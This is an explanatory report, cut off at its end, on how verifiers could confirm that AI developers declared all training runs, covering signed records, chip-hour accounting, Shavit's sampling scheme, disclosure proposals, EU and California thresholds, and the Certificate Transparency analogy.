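# Proving that no undeclared AI training runs took place: the completeness problem

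## What a signed training record proves and what it leaves out

The completeness problem in AI verification is how to show that a developer has declared all of its AI training runs. A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Laws in the European Union and California already attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and researchers have studied how states could check compliance with similar rules under a treaty. Such rules depend on developers declaring what they train. Whoever checks the declarations, whether a regulator, an auditor or a foreign state, is called the verifier here. Cryptography gives the verifier good tools for checking that a declared run happened as described, but much less help with a run the developer never declared. Some proposals for closing that gap would account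 for every hour of every AI chip, while others would rely on public logs, records kept by other companies, penalties and whistleblowers, or restrictions on the chips themselves.

Suppose a developer trains a model for a month and gives the verifier a signed record of the run. The record has an entry for each stage, covering the code, data, settings and state of the model, and each entry links to the one before it. The verifier checks every signature and link and finds no fault. The next month, the developer trains a second, larger model on the same machines without recording it. The first run's record is identical whether or not the second run happened, so checking it cannot reveal the second run.

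### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Hashes link the entries in such a record. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a standard function computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of its training data or weights while keeping them secret, but cannot swap in different ones later. A digital signature shows who vouched for an entry, since only the holder of a private key can produce it and anyone with the matching public key can check it. When each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, altering, reordering or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain from that point on. Someone outside the company must keep a copy of the latest hash, because the developer holds the key and could otherwise rewrite the whole chain.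 With that copy, the verifier can establish who signed the entries, their order, and that nobody has changed them since.

However, a developer can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Hardware attestation reduces this problem by using a security component inside the machine, which holds a private key that the machine's owner cannot read. As the machine starts, the component signs hashes of the software being loaded, so the verifier has evidence from the hardware about which software ran, as well as the developer's word.

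*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a small working version that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute built with the startup Mithril Security. It uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on the motherboards of most servers. The module first records hashes of the firmware and critical system files. It then binds the inputs of a training job (the procedure and the data) to the resulting weights, producing a certificate that an outsider can check. Without this binding, publishing the code and data would not settle where a set of weights came from, because running the same training twice generally gives different weights. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and no third party had audited it at the time of publication.

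*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, gives the most detailed account of what AI chips themselves could attest. Its approach builds on secure boot, a feature meant to guarantee that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could log the chip's activity and sign the log. Companies including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced related features, though Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that attackers could break the current versions.

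Even with flawless hardware, the signed record would not reveal the second run in the example. A verifier detects fraud by checking the record's entries for faults, such as an invalid signature or a mismatched hash, so this check cannot detect a run that has no entry. Attestation has the same limitation. If a chip produces no signed log for a week, the verifier cannot tell from the logs alone whether the chip sat idle or someone had switched the feature off.

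### Correctness and completeness

Let D be the set of runs that the developer declared, and R the set of runs that took place and that the rule covers. A declaration is *correct* if every run in D happened as described, and *complete* if every run in R is also in D. Baker and colleagues use the same two terms. The verifier can check the runs in D one by one, but has no list of the runs in R.

Better training records cannot show that no undeclared run took place. One genuine record establishes that a certain run took place, but even a thousand cannot rule out another, since all of them would be just as genuine if there had been one more run. To conclude that nothing else happened, the verifier needs a closed list of everything that could have happened. The verifier must have independent reason to think the list is complete and be able to check off each item.

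A shop's receipts prove the sales they record. To show that there were no other sales, a tax inspector wants numbered receipts, so that a missing one leaves a visible gap, and some assurance that the shop has only one receipt book. Hash links serve the same purpose as the receipt numbers. They protect the entries in a chain, but they can't show whether the developer keeps a second chain or did training that it never entered in any chain. For AI training, the most natural closed list is a physical one of chip-hours, which covers every chip the developer has for every hour in the period. If the verifier knew that this list was complete and could match every chip-hour to declared work, idleness or losses, none would be left for another run.

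### What a developer can leave out

An undeclared run is any training that a developer was required to declare but did not. It can happen in three ways, and the evidence that might expose it is quite different for each.

The run in the opening example is a *shadow run*, an undeclared run on a cluster (a group of AI chips that work together) that the verifier knows about. The verifier therefore at least knows where to look. Whatever the record contains, the machines were busy for a month, which had physical effects such as drawing power.

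In an *unlogged continuation*, the developer trains a logged model further and leaves the extra training out of the log. The signed record gives some protection because its last entry contains a hash of the final weights, and further training changes those weights. If the developer releases the altered model under the old record, anyone who can compute the hash of the released weights will see that it doesn't match. But most users of a commercial model reach it over the internet and never hold its weights, so they can't check the hash. Aguirre and Millet warn that a provider could have one model audited and put another into service without users being able to tell. They conclude that users need a verifiable way to identify the model they are using.

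The hash offers no protection if the developer keeps the altered copy for internal use. The original weights still match their hash, every entry in the record is still correct, and no outsider has the altered copy to compare. So a hash of the final weights can expose a substitution at release, but it cannot show that training stopped when the log ended.

An *off-book cluster* is a group of AI chips that the developer did not declare. Any training runs on it are also missing from the record. Attestation does little on its own to reveal such a cluster, because a verifier can notice a missing report only from a chip it knows should be reporting. The search has to start outside the declared sites, by tracing where the world's AI chips have gone.

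### The weakest part decides

Baker and colleagues arranged these problems into a scheme for checking international agreements, taking as their starting point a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites. They assume that organizations would have to declare both the large clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier then has four things to establish:

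- **1A.** The declared uses took place as declared.
- **1B.** The declared uses comply with the rule. An honestly declared model might, for example, lack an approval that it needed.
- **2A.** The declared clusters had no undeclared large-scale uses.
- **2B.** There are no undeclared large-scale clusters. This includes large numbers of chips that one owner has spread over many places.

If all four conditions hold, then no large-scale use of AI chips broke the rule. A signed record of a training run is relevant to 1A. Shadow runs come under 2A and off-book clusters under 2B. An unlogged continuation comes under 2A or 2B, depending on whose machines it ran on.

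A developer that wants to hide a violation needs only one way through, and if it is rational it will choose the way on which the verifier is least likely to catch it. The overall chance of detection is therefore roughly the lowest of the four:

P(detection) ≈ min(p1A, p1B, p2A, p2B)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of shadow runs. The regime as a whole would catch about 20% of violations, because a developer would choose the violation that is easiest to hide. Raising the first figure to 99.9% with better signatures would not change that. Baker and colleagues point out that this is an approximation. The easiest violation to hide might be too expensive, which would push the developer toward a riskier one. A developer could also combine smaller violations, partly inside declared clusters and partly outside them, so that neither part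 counts as large-scale. To prevent this, they suggest a buffer, such as setting the limit for each part at half the limit for the whole.

Work on signed and attested records can make a false declaration very risky, and a determined cheat would probably respond by not declaring the run at all. This is a reason to study completeness even though correctness is far from settled.

### Counting operations

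Rules on training need a measure of how large a run is. The usual one is FLOP, which stands for floating-point operations: single arithmetic operations on numbers with decimal fractions, added up over the whole run. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) gives this formula for estimating the total from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilization, the average share of that peak the chips reach in practice. In one of the Commission's examples, a small language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimates that this used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

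On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 5.6 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip available for one hour). That is 10,000 H100s for a little over 23 days, or 4,000 for about two months. The 4,000-chip run is close to what Baker and colleagues mean by "large-scale", which is thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 56 hours.

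A developer can also estimate compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text. For many large language models, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission lets developers use any method, provided that in their best judgment the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Comparing the two estimates helps test whether they are correct, because a developer who misstates one has to misstate the other to match. The comparison does not test completeness, because both formulas start from a particular run, and N and L cover only the chips and time that the developer has assigned to that run.

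The Commission's general rule is that the declared total must include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers fine-tuning and the generation of training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discarded. It excludes evaluations, exploratory research whose only product is what the staff learned, and the training of a larger model whose outputs are then used to teach a smaller one. A cluster can therefore spend weeks on work that enters no declared total, so unexplained activity does not by itself show that an undeclared run took place.

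### Which runs the law covers in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold among the main laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model matches or exceeds the most advanced models if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the notification may be due before training is complete. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement, including fines, began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's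 undated *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, and there is disagreement about whether it still covers the models that matter.

Article 52 requires a developer to demonstrate that the model it is notifying has met the condition, but not to demonstrate that no other model has. Its only provision for omissions is that the Commission may designate a model it has not been notified of if it "becomes aware" of one. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company may therefore have no legal duty to declare a model that it trains and keeps for its own research.

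California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53* explains that the law covers developers who have trained or begun training such a model, and that some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The summary in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists duties to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports. It does not include a duty to provide a list of training runs, so the state would mostly learn of a model from what its developer chose to publish.

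New York's RAISE Act is similar. It was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in October 2025 (MultiState, 2025), and she signed it that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet bind anyone.

No federal counterpart is in force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The order had also required developers of the most compute-intensive models to give the government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*). Companies also had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. An off-book cluster would violate this kind of duty to declare hardware, whereas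 the EU's notification duty and California's law both apply to models.

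## The case for accounting for every chip-hour

Supporters of compute accounting would use chip-hours as the closed list. If a developer can show that declared work, idle time and losses add up to nearly all the chip-hours it had, too few remain for a large training run. Baker and colleagues draw this conclusion for the clusters the accounts cover. The method rules out large shadow runs and large unlogged continuations on known machines, but it can't rule out runs on an off-book cluster, because those chips are never included in the total.

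### The balance

For one developer over a fixed period, the balance is:

capacity = declared work + idle time + losses + remainder

Every term is in chip-hours. Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period, so 100,000 chips have 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. It should include chips the developer rents as well as those it owns. The capacity figure has to come from a source other than the developer's own log, such as purchase records or a physical count. If the developer calculated capacity by adding up its logged jobs, the log would always account for 100% of it, even if it left out a training run.

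Declared work is the total chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours) of all logged jobs. It has to include experiments, serving customers and everything else the chips did, because listing only the large training runs would leave most of the capacity unexplained. Compute accounting is therefore more intrusive than a duty to report runs above a threshold.

Idle time covers chips that are switched off or waiting. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes downtime, spare machines kept ready for failures, and new racks that have not started work. The verifier needs separate evidence of idle time. If the developer enters whatever is left over as idle, the remainder will always be zero, and a hidden run could be counted as idle time. The same goes for losses, the hours in which chips worked but produced nothing the developer could declare, for instance because a job crashed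 and staff had to repeat part of it.

The remainder is whatever the other terms don't account for. It will never be exactly zero, but the verifier wants it to be smaller than the smallest run the rule is meant to catch.

Most large developers use several kinds of chip, so the accounts need a common unit. Dean and Larsen suggest "H100-equivalents", in which a chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two. However, the ratio between two chips depends on the job, since one may be much faster at arithmetic but only slightly faster at moving data. Suppose the accounts rate a chip at two H100s when it trains models as fast as three. The accounts for those chips would still balance, because the error reduces both sides by the same proportion, but 1,000 unexplained hours on them would appear as 2,000 H100-hours when they could do the work of 3,000. Dean and Larsen propose that companies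 publish their conversion ratios, which would let outsiders check for this error. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn more generally that ambiguities in how to count compute create loopholes in laws that rely on thresholds.

A harder problem is that an hour on a chip can contain very different amounts of work. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and how well the engineers have written the software. A developer could therefore declare a genuine job, overstate how long it took, and use the difference for something else. One of their remedies is to credit the developer only with the hours that an efficient team would have needed:

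chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilization)

Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP and says it took 8 million H100-hours. At 50% utilization, which Baker and colleagues describe as common for training, the run needed only 5.6 million. The other 2.4 million go into the remainder, and at the same utilization they could hold an undeclared run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But the developer may be telling the truth, since a run at 35% utilization would take about 8 million hours. Assuming high utilization raises false alarms about inefficient companies, while assuming low utilization leaves efficient companies room to hide work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help a developer reach the assumed efficiency. Their other two methods use sensors. One estimates the number of operations from power draw, and the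 other matches each chip's physical behavior to a declared job.

### Sampling from chips and hours

An auditor cannot examine 216 million chip-hours individually, so the auditor has to check a sample. The sample must be drawn from the list of chips and hours, because a sample drawn from the developer's log would never include a job missing from that log. If the auditor picks a chip and an hour at random and asks the developer for the record of what that chip was doing, the auditor may find an hour that has no record.

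If a fraction f of the chip-hours went to undeclared work, the chance that n random draws miss all of it is (1 − f)^n. With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 draws have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one undeclared hour. The formula does not depend on the size of the cluster, so for a given f, a large fleet needs no more draws than a small one. A run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization would take about 7 million H100-hours, or 3.3% of the chip-hours available from 100,000 chips over 90 days, and about 90 draws would be enough to find it with the same confidence. But further training of 10^23 FLOP would take only 0.03% of those hours, and 300 draws would have about a 9% chance of finding it.

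The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every undeclared hour it draws. If the developer can produce a convincing false record half the time, the chance of a miss becomes (1 − f/2)^n, which is 22% for the same 300 draws. The auditor would need about 600 draws to get back to 5%.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors pick out the jobs using the most compute and check whether they are research into more capable AI. This is a sensible way to find mislabeled jobs, but it would not find jobs that were never declared.

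### Shavit's scheme

An auditor who draws an hour from last month cannot go back and watch the chip. The chip has to have left a trace that its owner cannot edit. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described a way to create one, and much of the later work on compute accounting uses parts of the design. (Chinchilla is a language model trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.)

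While a large model is training, each chip holds part of its weights in memory. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software would pause at random moments, copy those weights to storage and record their hash. A developer who knew the schedule could load different weights just beforehand. Each part contains millions of values or more, which depend on the training data, the settings and the random starting point, so the copy identifies the run. For every recorded hash, the developer must supply a matching *training transcript*, which consists of the data in order, the settings and copies of the full weights from various stages. If the developer has no transcript that leads to those weights, the chip was doing something undeclared.

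Shavit did not expect the chips' security features to hold against a well-funded owner with unlimited physical access. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips, either on site or at a neutral location. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read the hashes and look for tampering, which usually leaves physical damage. An owner who refused to present a chip would invite the same suspicion as a company that refuses a financial audit.

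The number of inspections follows from the sampling formula. Let q be the share of the developer's chips that the run needed, and v the chance that one of those chips recorded at least one snapshot in the period that an inspection covers. To find the run with probability p, the inspectors must draw this many chips over the length of the run:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × v)

Shavit's example has one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, and a 30-day inspection period, so v is 95%. A run of about 10^25 FLOP that lasts a year needs at least 314 H100s. If the developer owns 100,000, then q is 0.31%, and inspectors need 771 draws a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit calculated the figure for runs and stockpiles of several sizes:

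| Size of run (FLOP) | Draws a year, 1,000 chips | Draws a year, 100,000 chips | Draws a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for training runs of 10^25 FLOP. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 of them a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would grow as chips become faster and more numerous, because the same run would then occupy a smaller share of them.

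These figures depend on several conditions. Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot from early in a run doesn't show that the run went on to cross it. The developer also has to keep transcripts for small runs, because an inspector who sees one chip's share of the weights cannot tell how large the run was. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 may not have been able to accept the new software, and governments could not trace the owners of some of them. For newer chips, Shavit proposes a directory that records each chip's owner from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips of the necessary quality.

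The most awkward condition concerns non-AI work. The same chips can run climate models, which have no weights to record, and Shavit had no straightforward way to tell such jobs from training. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt, and the assurance covers only the chips the developer lets the verifier monitor. Exempt chips belong in the remainder of the balance. A developer with 100,000 chips and a 5% exemption would have 5,000 chips that the verifier knew nothing about.

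### Checking that declared work was real

When every chip-hour needs a record, a developer hiding a training run has a reason to invent records. It could assign the run's hours to a harmless job that never took place, or that took less time than claimed. Compute accounting thus replaces an omission with a false statement that the verifier can test. The usual test is re-execution, which means rerunning part of a declared job on trusted machines to see whether it gives the declared result.

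Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original. Shavit adapted a method that needs less compute, called proof-of-learning, which other researchers had designed to let developers prove they own a model. The developer saves a copy of the weights every k steps. The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random and then chooses a few pairs of neighboring copies. For each pair, it loads the earlier copy, repeats the k steps with the declared data, and compares the result with the later copy. Hardware noise causes small differences, so the verifier accepts any difference below a set limit. It runs these checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the developer's data and weights stay secret.

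Proof-of-learning is not yet secure. Researchers have found ways to fabricate histories that pass the original test, and Shavit described the defenses as unproven rules of thumb. Compute accounting also faces a stronger opponent than the original method did. A developer concealing its own run has the true history to work from, which a thief claiming someone else's model lacks, and it might be willing to spend more on a false history than the run cost. Shavit left a secure method for this case as an open problem. The verifier has some advantages. The developer must hand over hashes of its transcripts before learning which tests the verifier will use, and the verifier can keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. The verifier could also require the developer to commit to its data and settings before training starts, when nobody can yet know what weights the chips will record. This is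 harder when the model learns from data it generates during the run.

Even a job that passes re-execution can be padding. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might claim more computation than a real job required, and they suggest checks for near-duplicate jobs and for code that does no useful work. They think the check for useless code is the hardest to build. It matters to the balance because each hour of padding the verifier accepts is counted as declared work instead of as part of the remainder.

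Much of a company's computing is also not training, and a large part of it is inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to repeating inference exactly and conclude that engineers could remove each with fairly straightforward methods. They suggest that the developer could move work unrelated to AI to other kinds of chip, or that the verifier could develop separate tests for it.

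Re-execution remains central to more recent designs. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that rival states could add to existing data centers. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the paper a working draft and invites experts to correct it. In the draft's online version, security depends on repeating computations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. Cankaya would replace the repetition and cross-checking with zero-knowledge proofs if these become practical. Such proofs let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

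### The disclosure proposals of November 2026

These technical systems are not ready to use. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, infers that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. On this view, verification tools would let them operate again. Two proposals from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, would instead begin with company records and human auditors.

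Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors should check the reports. The aim is "pacing", or delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. Lifland's main argument applies to almost any rule, including those that never mention compute. A company required to monitor its most capable models, or to wait some months before using a new model internally, could obey the rule on the machines that auditors see and break it on others. Auditors would therefore have to verify both that the compute they can see was used as the company says and that there is no hidden use elsewhere. Lifland has medium confidence in this reasoning.

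An earlier post, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, proposed minimum shares of compute for particular uses, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for openly published safety research. It would have given auditors the same access as a privileged employee. It said that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares if the government was willing to impose harsh penalties.

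Dean and Larsen published a procedure based on this idea a week after Lifland's article. For every job, the company logs the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also logs the code, the data and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it logs the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output will feed into training. The company then converts the hours to a common unit, uses AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs helped make AI more capable, and estimates idle time. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor verifies it.

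Their example disclosure assigns 64% of compute to capabilities research, 4% to other research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to screening for misuse, 2% to customer requests whose results the company used in training, and 7% to idle time. These add up to 100% with no line for unexplained hours, so the total is weak evidence of completeness unless the auditor has an independent figure for capacity. Lifland does say that auditors would need to verify the company's chip inventory. Under Dean and Larsen's procedure, each report would list unresolved discrepancies and estimate the error rate, and that estimate would be more useful to a verifier than the percentages.

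Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that class were wrongly labeled, 30 draws would miss all of it only about 4% of the time. However, because the projects are drawn from the log, this check cannot reveal a job that nobody logged. Finding such a job depends on the auditor's other work and on whether the job-scheduling software records everything the cluster runs.

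Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They claim that with stronger auditing, the error could stay at about 6% even if a company made a significant effort to cheat. In their blog version, they add that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". Nobody has yet tried the procedure on a company with a motive to cheat, so the 6% is a design target. It is also large for the policy they have in mind, which would cap capabilities research at 15% of compute. If the error is a share of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

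### How large a run could fit in the remainder

To find out what an error of a few percent could conceal, multiply the unexplained share by the formula for training compute. Take a developer with 100,000 H100s, a period of 90 days, a remainder of 5% and a utilization of 40%:

0.05 × 100,000 chips × 7.78 million seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. For a fleet of a million H100s, a 6% error leaves room for about 1.85 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. A single two-week report on that fleet could conceal nearly 3 × 10^25. The share of capacity that a run takes up depends heavily on the size of the fleet:

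| H100s, over 90 days at 40% utilization | Total capacity (FLOP) | Share taken by a run of 10^25 | Share taken by a run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 33% | more than the whole |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 1 million | 3.1 × 10^27 | 0.33% | 3.3% |

With an error of 5 or 6%, the balance alone can rule out a run at the EU threshold for a company with 10,000 chips, but not for one with 100,000. The accounts must therefore be most precise for the companies most likely to train the largest models. They must also become more precise as fleets grow and as developers need less compute to reach a given ability. For this reason, Baker and colleagues expect accounting based on outside measurements to suit the early stages of a verification regime, when a small undeclared share matters less.

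Supporters can reply that a 6% error does not let the developer use 6% freely, because random errors partly cancel over time. If each two-week report had an independent error of 6%, the average error over a year would be about 1.2%, and a run that took 6% all year would stand out. Errors that always go in the same direction, such as those from a wrong assumption about utilization, do not cancel.

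Random sampling also makes an undeclared run harder to hide. If the run had 5,000 of the 100,000 chips to itself, checking 59 chips at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To avoid being caught this way, the developer would have to hide the run under false records or inside the hours of genuine jobs. Re-execution and estimates of efficient running time are meant to detect this.

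Measurements from outside the chips could reduce the remainder further, because they do not depend on the developer's records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a chip drew while idle, training and running inference. A detector fitted only to the permitted work, idling and inference, flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. If large clusters gave similar results, a developer could no longer disguise a training run as idle time or inference. It might still hide one among declared training jobs, which this test did not include as permitted work. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When the operator trained a model during that recording, the detector could miss later training with no sign of a fault, so the verifier would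 have to supervise the recording.

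## The case for public logs that make unlogged models unusable

Compute accounting cannot cover chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Supporters of public logs would act later, when a developer tries to use a finished model. If cloud companies, customers and regulators refused every model whose training was missing from a public log, a developer could earn little from an unlogged run, whichever machines it had used, and the verifier would not need to find every such run. This idea is modeled on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

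### The DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. Browsers accept certificates issued by several hundred companies called certificate authorities. As the Google engineer Ben Laurie explains in *Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 article, any one of them can vouch for any domain. A single careless or compromised authority therefore puts every website at risk.

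In July 2011, an intruder in the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, began issuing certificates for domains including google.com. An attacker then used the google.com certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of the security firm that investigated the breach, identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. The investigators concluded that the absence of suspicious entries was not evidence that nothing else had happened.

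Since nobody could list the bad certificates, the only safe option was to distrust all of DigiNotar's certificates, including one that the Dutch government's internet services relied on. According to Laurie, this stopped people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars and from clearing customs electronically. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September. Two months later, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) proposed a public log of certificates to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for an authority to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge.

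### How certificate logs work

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, turned the proposal into a technical standard. In the usual case, it works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to a log in a form that browsers will not accept as a real certificate.
2. The log server checks that the submission comes from a recognized authority. It immediately returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which is the operator's signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time.
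3. The authority puts the timestamp into the finished certificate, and the website presents both to each visitor's browser.
4. The browser checks the timestamp's signature and rejects a certificate that lacks a valid one.
5. Domain owners, researchers and others read the new entries and look for certificates that nobody should have issued.

The browser receives a promise because proof that the entry is already in the log would take too long. A log runs on several machines in different places, and they have to agree on the order of entries before anyone can compute a proof. Laurie reports that certificate authorities found a possible delay of hours or even days unacceptable. Adam Langley acknowledges on his blog ImperialViolet (2012) that relying on a promise moves the problem from an authority that fails to publish to a log operator that breaks its promise. The gain is that outsiders can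 check the operator's work.

Chrome first applied the requirement in January 2015 to "extended validation" certificates, for which authorities make additional identity checks. It now covers all publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate with embedded timestamps needs them from two logs if it is valid for up to 180 days and from three if it is valid for longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Android has nearly the same rule, and Apple enforces its own policy, as Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* describes.

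Under Google's policy, unlogged certificates "will simply fail to validate" in Chrome, so nobody has to search for them, and issuing one is not treated as an offense. This gives a narrower kind of completeness than the one defined earlier. Enforcement ensures that every certificate browsers accept is logged, but an authority may have issued any number of others. Applied to AI, the same approach would ensure that every model used by those who check the log is in it. It would not establish that every training run is logged.

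### What a Merkle tree proves

A log is only useful if its operator cannot quietly remove or change entries. Certificate logs are append-only, meaning anyone can detect a removal or change. They do this with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one.

Take a log with four entries. The operator hashes each entry, giving a, b, c and d, then hashes these in pairs and hashes the two results together:

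g = H(a, b)  h = H(c, d)  k = H(g, h)

The last value, k, is called the root. It depends on every entry, so changing any entry would change the root. The operator signs and publishes the current root at regular intervals.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a given entry is in the log. To prove that the third entry is there, the operator supplies only d and g. The person checking hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get h, and combines g with h to get k. If k matches the signed root, the entry must be in the tree, because a false entry would give a different hash.

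Four entries need a proof of two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more:

proof size = ⌈log₂ n⌉ × 32 bytes

Anyone can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The standard's hash function produces 32-byte hashes, and checking an entry in a log of about a million (2^20) entries takes 20 of them, or 640 bytes. For a billion entries, the check would take 960 bytes.

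A *consistency proof* shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the four-entry log, whose root is k, grows to seven entries. The operator combines the three new entries into a hash l, and the new root is H(k, l). Anyone who kept k needs only l to check that the new root still covers the first four entries. Most proofs need more than one hash, but a log of a million entries needs at most 21, or 672 bytes.

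Both proofs cover only submitted entries, so neither can reveal a certificate that nobody logged. Because the browser refuses unlogged certificates, authorities have a reason to submit every certificate they want people to use.

### When an operator keeps two versions

A dishonest log operator could maintain two trees, showing browsers one that contains a rogue certificate for a bank and showing the bank one that doesn't. Each tree would be internally consistent, and every proof drawn from it would be valid.

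In the 2013 standard, Laurie and colleagues expected everyone who used a log to "gossip", or exchange the signed roots they had seen. Two conflicting roots signed by the same operator would prove misconduct. But in the revised standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), Laurie, Messeri and Stradling described gossip as an area of active research. They wrote that users had to treat each log as a trusted third party until gossip was ready.

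In practice, this protection comes mostly from other safeguards. A certificate needs timestamps from two log operators, so a corrupt authority would need both to cooperate. According to its *Certificate Transparency* log policy, Google also tests logs before accepting them, partly to confirm that they look the same "from every point of view". For years, Chrome required one of the logs to be Google's own. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reports that Chrome dropped this rule in April 2022, a year after it began auditing the timestamps that browsers encountered. The system therefore depends on a powerful company being willing to police it, as well as on the mathematics.

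### The Symantec certificates

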